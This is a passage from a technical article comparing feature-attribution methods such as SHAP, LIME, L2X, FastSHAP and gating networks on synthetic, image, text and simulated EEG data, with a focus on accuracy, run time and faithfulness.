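| Syn4 | 72 / 38 | 70 / 38 | 54 / 51 | 55 / 49 |
| Syn5 | 74 / 38 | 73 / 36 | 50 / 54 | 50 / 53 |
| Syn6 | 72 / 28 | 76 / 24 | 51 / 49 | 51 / 49 |

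Giving SHAP and LIME the number of features to select helps them on Syn1 to Syn3, where that number is exactly right. It hurts them on Syn4 and Syn5, as it did L2X, because half of the samples there have only three relevant features. The wrong number accounts for only part of their errors. When SHAP picked three features on Syn4, 34% were still irrelevant, and its true positive rate fell to 46%. With a perfect ranking, none of the three would have been irrelevant.

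On Syn1, SHAP makes almost no errors with a million samples, so XGBoost had probably not learned the product rule from 10,000. A post-hoc explainer reproduces the mistakes of the model it explains, and these are scored as the explainer's errors when a benchmark uses the data's true rule. LIME still performs poorly on Syn1 with a million samples, perhaps because a linear model approximates a product badly.

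More data does not help SHAP on the switch datasets, probably because SHAP averages over cases in which the switch is unknown. In the earlier example with three fair bits, y equals a if s is 0 and b if s is 1. For the sample s = 0, a = 1, b = 0, the Shapley values are 1/4 for s, 3/8 for a and −1/8 for b. The bit b does not affect this sample's label, but it gets a nonzero score because it would matter if s were unknown. With continuous features, an unused feature with an extreme value can outrank a relevant one with a mild value. The Shapley values are still correct in such cases, but the datasets' ground truth is the set of features that determine each sample's label, which Shapley values do not measure.

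SHAP picked the switch feature in 81% of the samples and LIME in 18%, averaged over the three switch datasets in a single run. Random selection would include it 45% of the time. The two branches of the rule have similar average outputs, so a linear model that averages over the other features would assign little effect to the switch alone. SHAP and LIME have no jointly trained prediction network that could use the choice of features as a signal, so a missing switch feature does not by itself prove leakage.

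On Syn4 with 89 noise features added, SHAP's F1 was 56 and LIME's was 25, compared with 66 for Hide&Seek. Ellinson and colleagues also built labels from California housing records, using a different rule in each of three regions divided by longitude. On that data, Hide&Seek scored 88, INVASE 83, SHAP 74, LIME 56 and L2X 52, so a gating network does not always beat a post-hoc explainer.

### Model evaluations and run times

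Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all 2^d subsets of the d features, so Kernel SHAP samples subsets instead. LIME and Kernel SHAP typically run the model thousands of times for each sample, while L2X runs its gating network once. Chen and colleagues timed the explanation of 10,000 samples on four artificial datasets, and LIME and Kernel SHAP were the slowest methods on all four. L2X was much faster than both, even with its training time included.

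Ellinson and colleagues found a different speed ranking. Training and then explaining 10,000 samples took 2 seconds with SHAP, 3 seconds with L2X and 10 minutes 54 seconds with LIME. They used Tree SHAP, an algorithm that exploits the structure of decision trees, so the SHAP time doesn't apply to neural networks.

LIME also explains each sample from scratch. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) combine LIME's linear scores with a trained selector. One network outputs a score for every feature and every class, and a gating network learns which altered copies of the sample to train that network on. The researchers object to LIME's random copies because few of the 2^d possible copies preserve the model's original prediction, so a limited number of random draws mostly misses them.

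### FastSHAP: one pass for Shapley values

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network that reads a sample and outputs its Shapley values in one pass. Correct Shapley values are too expensive to compute for a large training set, so the method uses the fact that they also solve a least-squares problem. For the sample (1, 0) under the product rule:

1. The two scores must add up to −1/4, the total change in the output.
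2. Revealing x1 alone changes the output by 1/4, and revealing x2 alone changes it by −1/4.
3. No pair of scores can match all three numbers. The pair with the correct total and the smallest squared errors is 1/8 and −3/8, which are the Shapley values.

Kernel SHAP fits a separate regression for each sample, while FastSHAP trains one network to produce the scores. Each training step draws a random subset of features, adds up the network's scores for them and reduces the squared difference between that sum and the change those features make in the model's output. The subsets come from a fixed distribution that the network can't influence, so it can't lower its loss by encoding the answer in a mask.

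FastSHAP needs the model's output for incomplete samples, which by default comes from a second network trained on random masks. REAL-X's prediction network trains in a similar way, but it keeps or drops each feature by coin flip, which almost never produces very small subsets. FastSHAP samples very small and very large subsets more often. With 196 image patches, about 8.6% of its masks keep exactly one patch, which should make its second network more reliable on small subsets.

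On three datasets with 12 to 96 features, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per sample to match FastSHAP's accuracy. FastSHAP took about 2 seconds to explain 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, and Kernel SHAP took 454 minutes. But FastSHAP also took 694 minutes to train, so it saves time only after about 1,530 images. On a set of larger photographs, it saved time after about 135.

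Like a gating network, FastSHAP takes a whole sample as input and outputs one number per feature. But its scores come from a separate explainer, and the original model still uses every feature.

### Finished model or limited predictor

Yang and colleagues' digit test shows why this difference complicates comparisons. They applied SHAP to a random forest that classified 96.8% of the images correctly, and SHAP selected a median of eight pixels per image. Its faithfulness score was 0.531, the lowest of all the methods, while LSPIN without its stability term reached 0.987. K-means clustering on images masked by SHAP's selections was 40% accurate, worse than on complete images.

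The forest, however, reads all 784 pixels, and its training doesn't force it to rely on only eight. The score measures how closely a pixel's importance tracks the damage from removing it, but if dozens of pixels carry the same information, removing any one of them hardly changes the prediction, so there is little damage to track. LSPIN's training removes all but a few pixels, so each remaining one matters more. LSPIN's clustering result may also depend partly on masks that reveal the digit. The test supports using LSPIN to build a sparse classifier, but it is weaker evidence about which method better explains an existing one.

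A bank that must explain decisions from a credit model already in use needs a post-hoc explainer, because LSPIN would produce a different model. L2X can be trained to explain the bank's model, but its prediction network only approximates that model, so the bank would still have to check that the original gives the same output from the selected features.

### Is gating faithful by construction?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how a model reached its output. The argument for gating is that the prediction network receives only the kept features, so its prediction must be based on them. LIME and SHAP do not guarantee this, because their scores summarize the model's outputs on altered samples.

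The guarantee covers only the prediction network, which receives nothing but the kept features. The gating network reads every feature, and the mask doesn't show which of them led it to keep troponin for one patient and a heart scan for another. If the choice of features itself carries information, a kept feature may serve only as a signal to the prediction network, as L2X's single pixels did, so being kept no longer implies that a feature is important.

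Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, make a broader version of this argument for text. People who see highlighted words assume that the words summarize the relevant parts of the text or give evidence for the decision. Highlights from a two-network model can satisfy the usual definition of faithfulness without doing either, and they then mislead readers.

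In some of Jacovi and Goldberg's cases, which they call Trojan explanations, the mask itself encodes the class. For example, the position of a highlight could stand for a class, or commas could stand for one class and periods for another. They tested for this by training a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from its mask alone, without the words. For the 2016 rationale method of Lei and colleagues, the classifier was right 69% of the time on film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing, and 41% of the time on news articles in four categories, compared with 25% for guessing. For FRESH, which trains its two networks separately, it was right 54% of the time on the reviews and 35% on the news articles. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that the prediction networks use the signal. Masks could also differ between classes even if the model isn't using them as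 a code, for example if people tend to put praise and complaints in different places.

Their other main case, the dominant selector, involves no code. For example, a reviewer might enjoy a film about the history of Iran and be disappointed only that it was short. A gating network that has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews could wrongly classify this one as negative, then keep only "disappointed" because its training also rewarded highlights that resemble people's. The prediction network would receive "disappointed" and predict "negative". A reader would conclude that the model had misunderstood that word, although replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the decision. REAL-X's random masks would not prevent this, since "disappointed" really does suggest a negative review.

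Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first predicts from the complete text. A selector then picks words, and the same model must give the same prediction from those words alone. Because the highlight is chosen after the decision, it can't have caused it, and readers can treat it as evidence for the decision. This doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas the 2016 method made 22% more errors on IMDB film reviews than a similar model that read the full text.

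This gives up the limit on what the predictor receives, which was the main reason to use gating for small datasets. The check is also easy to pass. In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a long, mixed review of a book holder, the word "nice" supports a positive prediction but leaves out every complaint. They recognize that many highlights would pass, and suggest choosing words that explain why the model predicted one class instead of a specific alternative.

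### Soft weights as importance scores

A hard gate of 0 is easy to interpret because it keeps the feature's value from reaching the prediction network. With a soft weight such as 0.3, the next layer can scale the value back up, so the size of the gate alone does not show how much the feature matters unless training restricts the later weights.

TabNet's attention masks divide weight among the features at each of several steps. Many features get exactly zero, so the masks lie between hard selection and soft weighting. They have recovered the true features in artificial data. But *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on census data in which learned mask and attention scores agreed little with Kernel SHAP. That disagreement alone doesn't show which scores were wrong.

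An October 2026 study by Deshmukh and colleagues compares soft gates with a stronger benchmark. They simulated EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes record on the scalp, using a standard model of a small region of the brain. They then used a neural network to infer four settings of the simulation, such as the strength of the connections between groups of neurons. Its inputs were seven summary features, such as total signal power and dominant frequency, measured at five electrodes.

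The researchers trained a small gating network jointly with the rest of the system to give each feature a weight between 0 and 1 for each sample. One version set the weights independently, and another made them add up to 1. Neither had a sparsity penalty. A feature's gate score is the average of its weight times its absolute standardized value. Their benchmark was the drop in R² after removing each feature in turn and retraining the whole system. They repeated everything with nine random seeds.

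| Feature | Drop in R² when removed | Score, independent gates | Score, competing gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 | 0.094 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 | 0.087 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 | 0.123 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 | 0.124 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 | 0.126 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 | 0.132 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 | 0.124 |

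Total signal power mattered five times as much as any other feature, yet it had the lowest score under independent gates and the second-lowest under competing ones. The rank correlation between gate scores and the benchmark was −0.61 for independent gates and −0.56 for competing gates, and it was negative on average even when Deshmukh and colleagues used the weights alone (−0.30 and −0.21). Poor training doesn't explain this, since R² was 0.791 without gates, 0.792 with independent gates and 0.761 with competing gates. The two kinds of gate agreed fairly well (correlation 0.64), so a consistent ranking across training runs is not evidence that the ranking is right.

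The benchmark also has a weakness, because it measures how hard a feature is to replace. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility both reflect how fast the signal varies. If they carry much the same information, removing either one would do little harm, while removing both might do a lot. Their high gate scores may therefore be more accurate than the benchmark suggests. Redundancy doesn't explain the low gate score for total signal power, because no other feature could replace it.

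The result applies less directly to LSPIN, whose penalty pushes most gates to 0 or 1. In the EEG study, training did not reward the network for closing gates, and the scores suggest none came close to closing. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend checking learned weights against retraining before reporting them as importance. This takes seven extra training runs per seed with seven features, but would take 20,000 with 20,000 genes, so a biologist could run the check only for a short list or for groups of genes.
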